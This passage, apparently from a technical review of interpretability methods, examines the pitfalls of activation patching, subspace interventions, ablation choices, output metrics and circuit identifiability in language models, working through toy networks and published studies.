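A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second one, by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely visible with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

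On the Mary-and-John task, noise and swaps identified different heads. One head in layer 0, L0H10, normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first, but it scored as harmful in the noise experiments when the metric was probability. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed this attention pattern. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. They recommend swaps but don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise.

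Even if a model handled noise perfectly, adding noise to the subject and replacing it with another subject would measure different things. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" leaves a landmark in the sentence, while enough noise removes even the information that the subject is a landmark.

Full access helps here because the researcher can run as many prompt pairs as she likes. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country and age, but the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre share a city. If a head's output changes as much between the two Paris landmarks as between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the head isn't responding to the city alone. But the weights don't reveal every property on which two prompts differ, so she can only rule out the ones she thinks of.

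### Heads, features and directions

Patching a head replaces everything the head writes at the patched position, while patching a neuron replaces one number. Researchers also patch learned features, which often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. An effect measured for "the feature for Paris" in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another.

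Other researchers patch a single direction. Let *h(a)* and *h(a')* be a layer's activations under the two prompts and *v* a direction of length 1. Patching along *v* in the baseline run gives

*h(a') + [v·h(a) − v·h(a')] v*,

which changes how far the activation extends along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds *v* by training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts *v* until the patch produces the desired answer.

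Such a patch can have an effect that patching the whole layer does not have. Suppose a layer has two hidden units and its output is 2*h₂*. The state is (1, 0) under the treatment and (−1, 0) under the baseline. Unit 1 distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is connected but dormant, since it is 0 under both prompts. Here are the results of patching the baseline run:

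| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −2 |

The prompts differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 because of unit 1, but the direction affects the output through unit 2. Patching along it activates unit 2, which is inactive on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch makes the model behave as if the layer carried the information. The patch violates an assumption that Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity.

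Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model by training two directions in GPT-2 small to encode which of the two names comes first. One was in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had not found to contribute to the task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that MLP. They patched each direction, then patched it again without its disconnected part.

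| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Share of prompts where the model names John |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

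Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the stream direction's. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output.

The same numbers could also arise if the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to hold in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

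### The reply, and the question in 2026

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree that the phenomenon Makelov et al. describe will be common, but they regard it as a fact about the network's geometry. They would count a patch that reveals a usable route as evidence of latent causal structure.

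Wu and colleagues base their main technical argument on a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network has hidden units (*x*, 0, *x*) and output 2*h₂* + *h₃*, so it copies its input. Makelov and colleagues treat unit 3 as the true route and the direction (1, 1, 0) as illusory. Wu and colleagues calculate that unit 3 keeps only 20% of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, so a test based on that loss would also reject the true route.

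The 20% figure assumes that we leave the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch along a direction requires, unit 3 keeps its whole effect. So does the illusory direction, because the connected parts of both point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, more than the true route's 20%. The test can't identify the illusion in this network either way, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it here, though not because of the 20%.

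The toy case settles little about transformers. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy model's hidden layer would make the illusory direction the true route and vice versa. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream that bypasses them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether boundaries between components are meaningful, as they must be for a researcher to say which component does what.

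Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed the predicted name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In a separate test on factual recall, the original study trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others, so each direction might only insert one particular answer.

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, when changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-unit example, the diagonal patches change the output by 2 and −2, and patching both units changes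 it by 0. DAS is usually trained to maximize the probability of the desired answer, which favors patching a part with a large effect and leaving out the part that opposes it.

The published scores of CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, fit this explanation. On ten tasks unaffected by an error in the benchmark's code, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods, which don't train on the patch's effect, did so in 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective. At the last state before the output, patching everything reproduces the total effect exactly, but patching a direction trained in the usual way could produce a much larger effect, 2.98 times the total in one model given film reviews. Training the direction to match the total effect removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

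In the same model, a learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 accounted for 0.86 of the total effect, while the whole state there accounted for 0.10. Freezing the later attention patterns removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the direction worked mainly by making later heads attend to that word. At some other positions, a learned direction had a measurable effect even though the whole state had none, but most of these effects were small.

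A larger effect from a direction than from the whole state is neither necessary nor sufficient for an illusion. The stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%), and the illusory direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also say their comparison leaves open whether to call the excess an illusion or latent structure.

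The two MLP results measure indirect effects through different mediators. The effect through the whole hidden layer is −8% of the clean logit difference, and the effect through the layer's projection on the learned direction is 46.7%. Both values are exact, but it would be a mistake to report the second as the layer's contribution.

Another defence is to choose directions without using the patch's effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible. This would exclude the diagonal split above, in which each projection determines the other.

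### States that no input produces

The patched state (0, 1) in the two-unit example doesn't occur under either prompt. Any patch, whether or not it uses a learned direction, usually gives later layers a combination of values that no prompt produces, unless it replaces everything those layers read. The network still returns a number, but its training may not have shaped how it responds to that combination.

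Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce states outside the natural distribution, unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

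Grant and colleagues also tested three methods in use: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. They used earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, patched states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. The researchers add that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

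Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer's weights multiply a change by zero, the change can't affect anything computed through those weights. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a patch that moves it from 2 to 7 leaves the behaviour unchanged, even if 7 never occurs alongside the rest of the state.

A harmful case in the paper has two classes of input, A and B, and three hidden units that are inactive at or below zero. Adding the average difference between the classes changes the network's answer from B to A for both B inputs, which looks like a successful intervention. For one of them, however, the change comes entirely through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input of either class. The experiment has therefore produced the answer A in a way the network never does naturally. In an extended version, the third unit also supports another answer, C. A context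 signal that has no effect on natural inputs can then switch the patched network's answer to C, which testing the patch in only one context would not reveal.

Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim. The active third unit undermines the claim that natural inputs reach the answer the same way, but not the claim that this patch changes the answer. A researcher can check for such divergences by recording which units are active in patched runs but not in any ordinary run.

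To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. If a patch should produce a state with location "Rome" and language "English", the term pulls the patched vector towards the average of natural vectors with both properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering the patch's accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified version of the term alone cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

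The authors acknowledge that the remedy lowers the risk without removing it, and they have no general procedure for deciding which divergences are harmful. Distance is also an imperfect warning. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a patch along one direction never moves the state further than a patch of the whole state would. Such a patch can still open an unused route. In the two-unit example, the patched state (0, 1) has the same length as the natural states.

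### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers who want to remove a component's contribution often have no particular second prompt in mind. They replace its activation with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a randomly chosen prompt. These replacements can give different results. Suppose a mediator *m* is 1 on half of all prompts and 3 on the other half, and the output is (*m* − 2)², which is 1 on every prompt. Replacing the mediator with zero changes the output to 4, replacing it with its average of 2 changes the output to 0, and replacing it with its value on a random prompt leaves the output at 1.

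| Replacement value | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | +3 |
| The mean, 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The value on a random prompt | 1 | 0 |

Zero has no special meaning for most activations. The mean is at least central, but here it is 2, a value the mediator never takes. Mean ablation does not give a natural effect, because an average over prompts is usually not *M(a')* for any prompt. Like a controlled effect, it holds the mediator at the same chosen value for every prompt. When the output is linear in the mediator, mean ablation and resampling give the same average result, because the average of a linear function equals the function of the average.

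Resampling uses values that do occur, but it breaks the link between a prompt and its own counterpart. Judging from the two definitions, it therefore resembles the randomised interventional effects used in epidemiology. Breaking the link can change the result a lot. In the earlier toy network with shared words *w*, patching each prompt with the value from its own partner gave an average output of 2, whereas patching with a value drawn at random from all the baseline runs gives 1. The pooled mediation formula also gives 1, which is wrong if the researcher wants the natural effect.

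A reader can't tell from the method's name which of these a study computed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses "resample ablation" to mean ordinary noising with a chosen corrupted prompt, which does give a natural effect.

### Is the topic a confounder?

An average effect depends on the mix of prompts used to compute it. If a head has an effect of 2 on prompts about politics and 0 on prompts about sport, the average is 1 for an even mix and 1.6 when four fifths of the prompts are political. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, treat this kind of dependence as confounding. They argue that toxic language is more common when the topic is politics, so a search for the components behind toxic answers may find components that respond to politics.

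They had two small chat models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics, whose toxicity rates ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini. They estimated each MLP's indirect effect from recorded activations, without patching. They weighted each response by how well its activations fitted other prompts, and chose the weights to balance the topics.

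After this adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears. They call the experiments preliminary and had not yet disabled the MLPs they identified to see whether toxicity fell. Their method also assumes positivity, that is, that any question could have occurred with any activation. This assumption may fail because a question determines the activations it produces. To reduce the problem, they compressed the questions and activations to 25 dimensions each.

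"Confounding" reasonably describes what can go wrong in their own method. Recorded activations and answers have common causes in the rest of the text and the network, and a compressed summary of the question omits some of these causes. They make the same criticism of activation patching, but it doesn't apply there because the researcher sets both the prompt and the activation, and the topic can affect the model only through the prompt.

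Differences in topic can still make a patching study misleading in two ways. If one prompt in a pair is about politics and the other is about gardening, the change of topic is part of the treatment, which researchers can avoid by using pairs on the same topic. If each pair keeps to one topic but the effect varies between topics, topic modifies the effect, and researchers can report each topic separately or weight the topics to match the use they care about. Full access to the model makes both remedies easy, but researchers still have to decide which mixture of topics their claim covers.

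### The output metric

A patch changes the whole distribution over next tokens, and the metric reduces this change to one number. Zhang and Nanda compared three metrics: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched run's distribution is from the clean run's. They recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

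Measuring effects in probability can understate components that hurt the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose only two answers are possible and the logit difference in the corrupted run is −3, so the right answer has a probability of 0.047. Restoring a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises this probability to 0.269, while restoring one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.007. Both components change the logit difference by the same amount, but the helpful one appears more than five times as important when measured in probability.

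The metric can also create an interaction. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference has no interaction with the rest of the model on that scale. On the probability scale, it adds 0.10 if the logit difference starts at −4 and 0.38 if it starts at −2. If the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the clean run with the component reset, denoising gives an effect of 0.10, noising gives 0.38, and the interaction term is 0.28.

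If a patch makes the model answer "the" instead of either name but lowers both names' logits equally, the logit difference doesn't change. The divergence from the clean distribution would reflect the shift, but it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the patched model gives the intended answer, so it misses any change too small to produce a new answer. This was part of the dispute over the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues consider its 46.7% effect important despite the 4.2% accuracy, because three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as an effect of about 50%, since it halves a logit difference that was almost zero.

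Accuracy is equally insensitive at its maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 cases in which a learned direction at the last state exceeded the total effect. In 317 of them, both the direction and the whole state gave the intended answer on every test pair, so accuracy was the same for both. All of these metrics can be calculated from the same stored logits, so reporting several requires no additional runs.

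## Does a measured effect identify the circuit?

Once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the replacement value and the metric, a patched run gives the exact effect of a chosen component. Many papers then claim that a particular set of components is *the* circuit for a behaviour. An exact effect is not enough to support this claim, which implies that no other set explains the behaviour equally well.

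### Two circuits for XOR

XOR is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This invented network computes it with four hidden units and answers 1 whenever *y* is above 0.5:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*, *h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)*, *h₃ = x₁ + x₂*, *h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)*,

*y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄*.

| *x₁*, *x₂* | *h₁ + h₂* | *h₃ − 2h₄* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
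| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units check whether one input exceeds the other. The last two add the inputs and cancel the sum when both are 1. Each pair computes XOR by itself, in a different way.

The treatment input is (1, 0) and the baseline input is (0, 0). All four units are 0 under the baseline, so resetting a unit to its baseline value is the same as deleting it. Resetting *h₁* in the treatment run lowers *y* from 2 to 1, and setting it to its treatment value in the baseline run raises *y* from 0 to 1. Both indirect effects through *h₁* are therefore 1, with no interaction, and the same is true of *h₃*. These effects are known exactly, but they give no reason to prefer {*h₁*, *h₂*} to {*h₃*, *h₄*} as the circuit for XOR.

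Of the 16 possible sets of hidden units, six give the right answer on all four inputs when we delete the other units. These are the two pairs, three of the four sets of three, and the whole network. Only the two pairs contain no unnecessary units, and they share no units.

Stricter tests don't settle the choice between the pairs. If we require a circuit to reproduce *y* itself, only the whole network passes, because each pair produces only half of *y*. Testing inputs other than 0 and 1 gives conflicting results. The network outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5), which matches only the second pair, and 1 at (2, 0), which matches only the first. The network uses both pairs at once, so naming either one as its only method would be a mistake.

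A single circuit can also have several interpretations. On the four input combinations, *h₃* is 0, 1, 1 and 2. It could be described as testing whether at least one input is on or as counting how many are on, and both descriptions fit every run.

Trained networks have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) builds on an earlier study from the same group, which trained MLPs on Boolean functions. The MLPs were small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation and check each against the usual criteria. They tried finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, and also starting with an algorithm and then looking for the part of the network that carries it out. Neither strategy gave a unique answer at any stage, because several circuits, interpretations, algorithms and locations met the criteria.

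*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when this happens, again with small MLPs and Boolean tasks. Networks with larger hidden layers contained significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. The trend with size is a reason for concern about language models, but they are far larger than these networks, so the trend may not extend to them.

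### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Researchers usually support a circuit claim by testing for one or more of three properties, each with a different patching experiment. The last column shows the results for {*h₁*, *h₂*}.

| Property | Patching experiment | {*h₁*, *h₂*} |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: the circuit reproduces the behaviour without the rest | Noise everything outside the circuit | Passes |
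| Necessary: the behaviour fails without the circuit | Noise the circuit and leave the rest alone | Fails, because *h₃* and *h₄* still give the answer |
| Minimal: the circuit has no superfluous part | Noise everything outside the circuit, then also each member in turn | Passes |

Faithfulness scores mostly measure a circuit's sufficiency and give little information about its necessity. The two can differ widely because of interactions, as they do for the 26 attention heads that identify the indirect object in GPT-2 small.

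A component can be necessary to the full model but absent from a sufficient circuit. Deleting *h₄* makes the XOR network output 1 for the input (1, 1), because nothing then cancels *h₃*. But the circuit {*h₁*, *h₂*} computes XOR without *h₄*. A search for units whose removal breaks the model would find only *h₄*, which computes nothing useful on its own.

When a researcher tests minimality by removing one component at a time, the result depends on the order of removal, as it did in the searches over AND gates. If she removes *h₁* first and then whatever else has become superfluous, she ends with {*h₃*, *h₄*}, whereas starting with *h₃* leaves {*h₁*, *h₂*}. Both pairs are minimal, so minimality excludes superfluous components but doesn't determine which pair to choose.

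In deeper networks, two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can give different results. Suppose an early component *E* copies the input, a late component *R* copies *E*, the output copies *R*, and the proposed circuit is *R* alone. If a researcher restores *R*'s clean activation in the corrupted run, the clean output returns. If she instead runs the clean prompt with *E* corrupted and recomputes *R*, the clean output disappears. The first test shows that *R*'s clean activation is enough for the later components to produce the clean output, while the second also checks whether the circuit includes the components that supply *R* with its information.

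In 2024 Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for claims of this kind but, as Méloux and colleagues point out, the tests apply to a circuit that someone has already chosen. Both XOR pairs would pass a test of whether a circuit gives the network's answers, however many samples the test used. Rankings of discovery methods have the same limitation, since two methods in the competition Arad and colleagues report could both score well while finding different circuits.

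### How stable are discovered circuits?

If the evidence identified a single circuit, a search should find roughly the same one on fresh data. Méloux and colleagues tested this with edge attribution patching (EAP) and several variants, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either.

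When the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small was computed exactly on individual prompts, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for a typical edge. With the approximate scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

An average can be reliable even with this much variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, 1,000 independent prompts determine the average to within about 3%. But a search uses a cutoff to decide which edges to keep, so a small change in the averages can reverse the decision for edges near the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about the selection step.

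They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original prompts and repeated the search on each. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, averaged over models and tasks, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. Circuits found on paraphrased prompts overlapped more, with an average index of 0.799. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the second excludes the subject-verb agreement task, for which the researchers made no paraphrases.

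Changing the method could alter the resulting circuit more than changing the data did. On the year-completion task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model's answer about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, as we would expect if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

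On the indirect-object task, by contrast, the circuits in the same comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. When all the circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour, differences between them are weak evidence that the behaviour has several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the instability they measured may come from small samples or poor approximations.

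They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 0.75. Several of the indirect-object circuits had seven edges or fewer.

### Better scores and different templates

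*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that some of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP with integrated gradients multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient over several steps from the corrupted to the clean input. The paper's method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step.

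Suppose an activation stays the same in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and rises by 2 in the second, where the gradient is 1. CEAP gives 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 2. The older method multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 2 × 2.5 = 5, because it includes the gradient from the step in which the activation didn't change. On four separate samples of 1,000 prompts per task, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with the older method.

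Better scoring did not remove the dependence on wording. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates for the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Méloux and colleagues found higher overlap for paraphrases, but their circuits were averaged over whole datasets, so their finding doesn't contradict this result.

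Each circuit here may be the right explanation for its own template, and the mistake is to assume that one circuit serves the whole task. This differs from the XOR network, where two circuits explain the same answers to the same inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task has practically unlimited phrasings. In one of their examples, they patched a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt into the run on another, and the model came to favour singular verbs.

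They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, which other researchers had proposed as a way to get compact circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The model may therefore be reusing the same parts across tasks instead of merging its methods for one task.

An older warning about faithfulness now looks less serious. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that a circuit can be faithful on average but score very badly on individual prompts. Their work is also among the evidence that Méloux and colleagues cite for the sensitivity of results to the kind of ablation. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher, the extreme scores on single prompts come mostly from the formula

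*unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in the metric) / (model's change in the metric)|*.

Suppose switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the metric by 0.8 in the full model and 0.6 in the circuit, so the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the changes on another prompt are 0.01 and 0.11, the unfaithfulness is 10, although the gap between circuit and model is half as large.

Their data follow this pattern. Prompts on which the model's behaviour changed little tended to have the worst scores but the smallest gaps. For one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. So an extreme score doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit's output is far from the model's. The circuit may still be a poor account of the model's behaviour on that prompt, since a response eleven times as strong as the model's is wrong even when both are small.

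### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it compares the network with a proposed algorithm under many interventions. For the sentence about Mary and John, a simple algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving the drink was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

The researcher chooses a part of the network's activations to represent this variable. She runs the network on the Mary-and-John sentence, in which the second person gives the drink, but replaces that part with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives the drink. The same replacement in the algorithm changes its output from "Mary" to "John", so the network should now output "John" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

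The result depends on how the researcher is allowed to choose the part of the network that represents the variable. She chooses it using an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. She assigns some of these coordinates to the variable, patches them, and reverses the map to turn them back into activations. The simplest map uses individual neurons as the coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains the map and ordinarily allows only rotations and other orthogonal linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit.

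Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the test becomes nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, for replacement values that come from actual inputs, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
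4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

By the second assumption, each activation still contains enough information to identify the input, so an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would output after a given replacement. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network produce that output. The map can send the patched state to that activation, so the map does the algorithm's computation and the network only outputs the result.

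The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A flexible nonlinear map perfectly aligned the indirect-object algorithm with Pythia language models that had random weights, at all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After training, the two smallest models still could not do the task, but a nonlinear map could align the algorithm with them as well. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

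There are several replies, some from Sutter and colleagues themselves. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, so the map had not found a general variable for the order of the names. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one unsuitable algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear map. They think a larger map would have succeeded, but the result shows that the test can still reject an algorithm when the map's capacity is limited.

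Another reply is to keep the maps linear, so that the theorem doesn't apply. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear maps' accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, so they too may learn part of the task. A linear map can also produce the subspace illusion.

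A causal abstraction result is most convincing when the map is simple, works on names and phrasings absent from its training data, and fails on an untrained network. Even if a result passes all these checks, a second algorithm might pass them too.

### Should papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate dormant routes, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Finding a large patching effect doesn't test any of these assumptions, so in their view a good validation score can't replace stating them.

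The first audit covered ten well-known papers, including the one that introduced the indirect-object circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three did so in part. A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no dedicated section.

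The second result is weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the audit deliberately, and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the practice is either. The two coders agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu read the disagreement as a sign that papers are unclear, but an unclear coding rule could also cause it.

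Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want researchers to state in the abstract whether a paper makes a causal claim and how it supports that claim. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions, say what evidence would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become a formality.

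Most of this would be unnecessary for a component's effect on one prompt pair, but it is useful for circuits. For the XOR network, a researcher could honestly report in one sentence that {*h₁*, *h₂*} gives the right answer on all four inputs with the other units deleted, and that they did not search for other circuits that do the same. Readers would then know that this circuit has not been shown to be the only one. Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of causal claims, similarly recommend reporting an equivalence class, which is the set of all explanations the experiments can't tell apart. Here the class of minimal circuits would be the two pairs.

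### Is success in practice enough?

Some researchers think uniqueness is the wrong goal. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent move towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge a method by measurable progress on a practical task instead of by whether it explains the model. On this view, a circuit that helps an engineer change or monitor a model is useful even if another circuit would have worked equally well. Lin and Liu do not object to such work, provided researchers describe the results without causal language.

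The pragmatic view is clearly right for some tasks. An engineer who wants a smaller XOR network needs only a sufficient circuit, so she can keep either pair and delete the other.

To remove the behaviour, she needs to know about both pairs, because deleting {*h₁*, *h₂*} leaves every answer unchanged, even though that circuit passed its tests of sufficiency and minimality. A practical test would reveal this failure immediately, which is a point in favour of the pragmatic approach, but it would miss a failure that appears only on inputs outside the test. For example, if she keeps only {*h₁*, *h₂*} because it works on the four usual inputs, the smaller network's output will differ from the original's at (0.5, 0.5).

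Joshi and colleagues therefore see causal analysis as a complement to practical testing, because it can specify when success should carry over to new conditions. Success did not carry over for the plural-verb circuit, which promoted singular verbs on another prompt. An engineer who can test a model on every kind of input it will receive has little need to know whether her circuit is unique. If the model will receive phrasings nobody has tested, she has to rely on an assumption about which mechanism it will use to process them.
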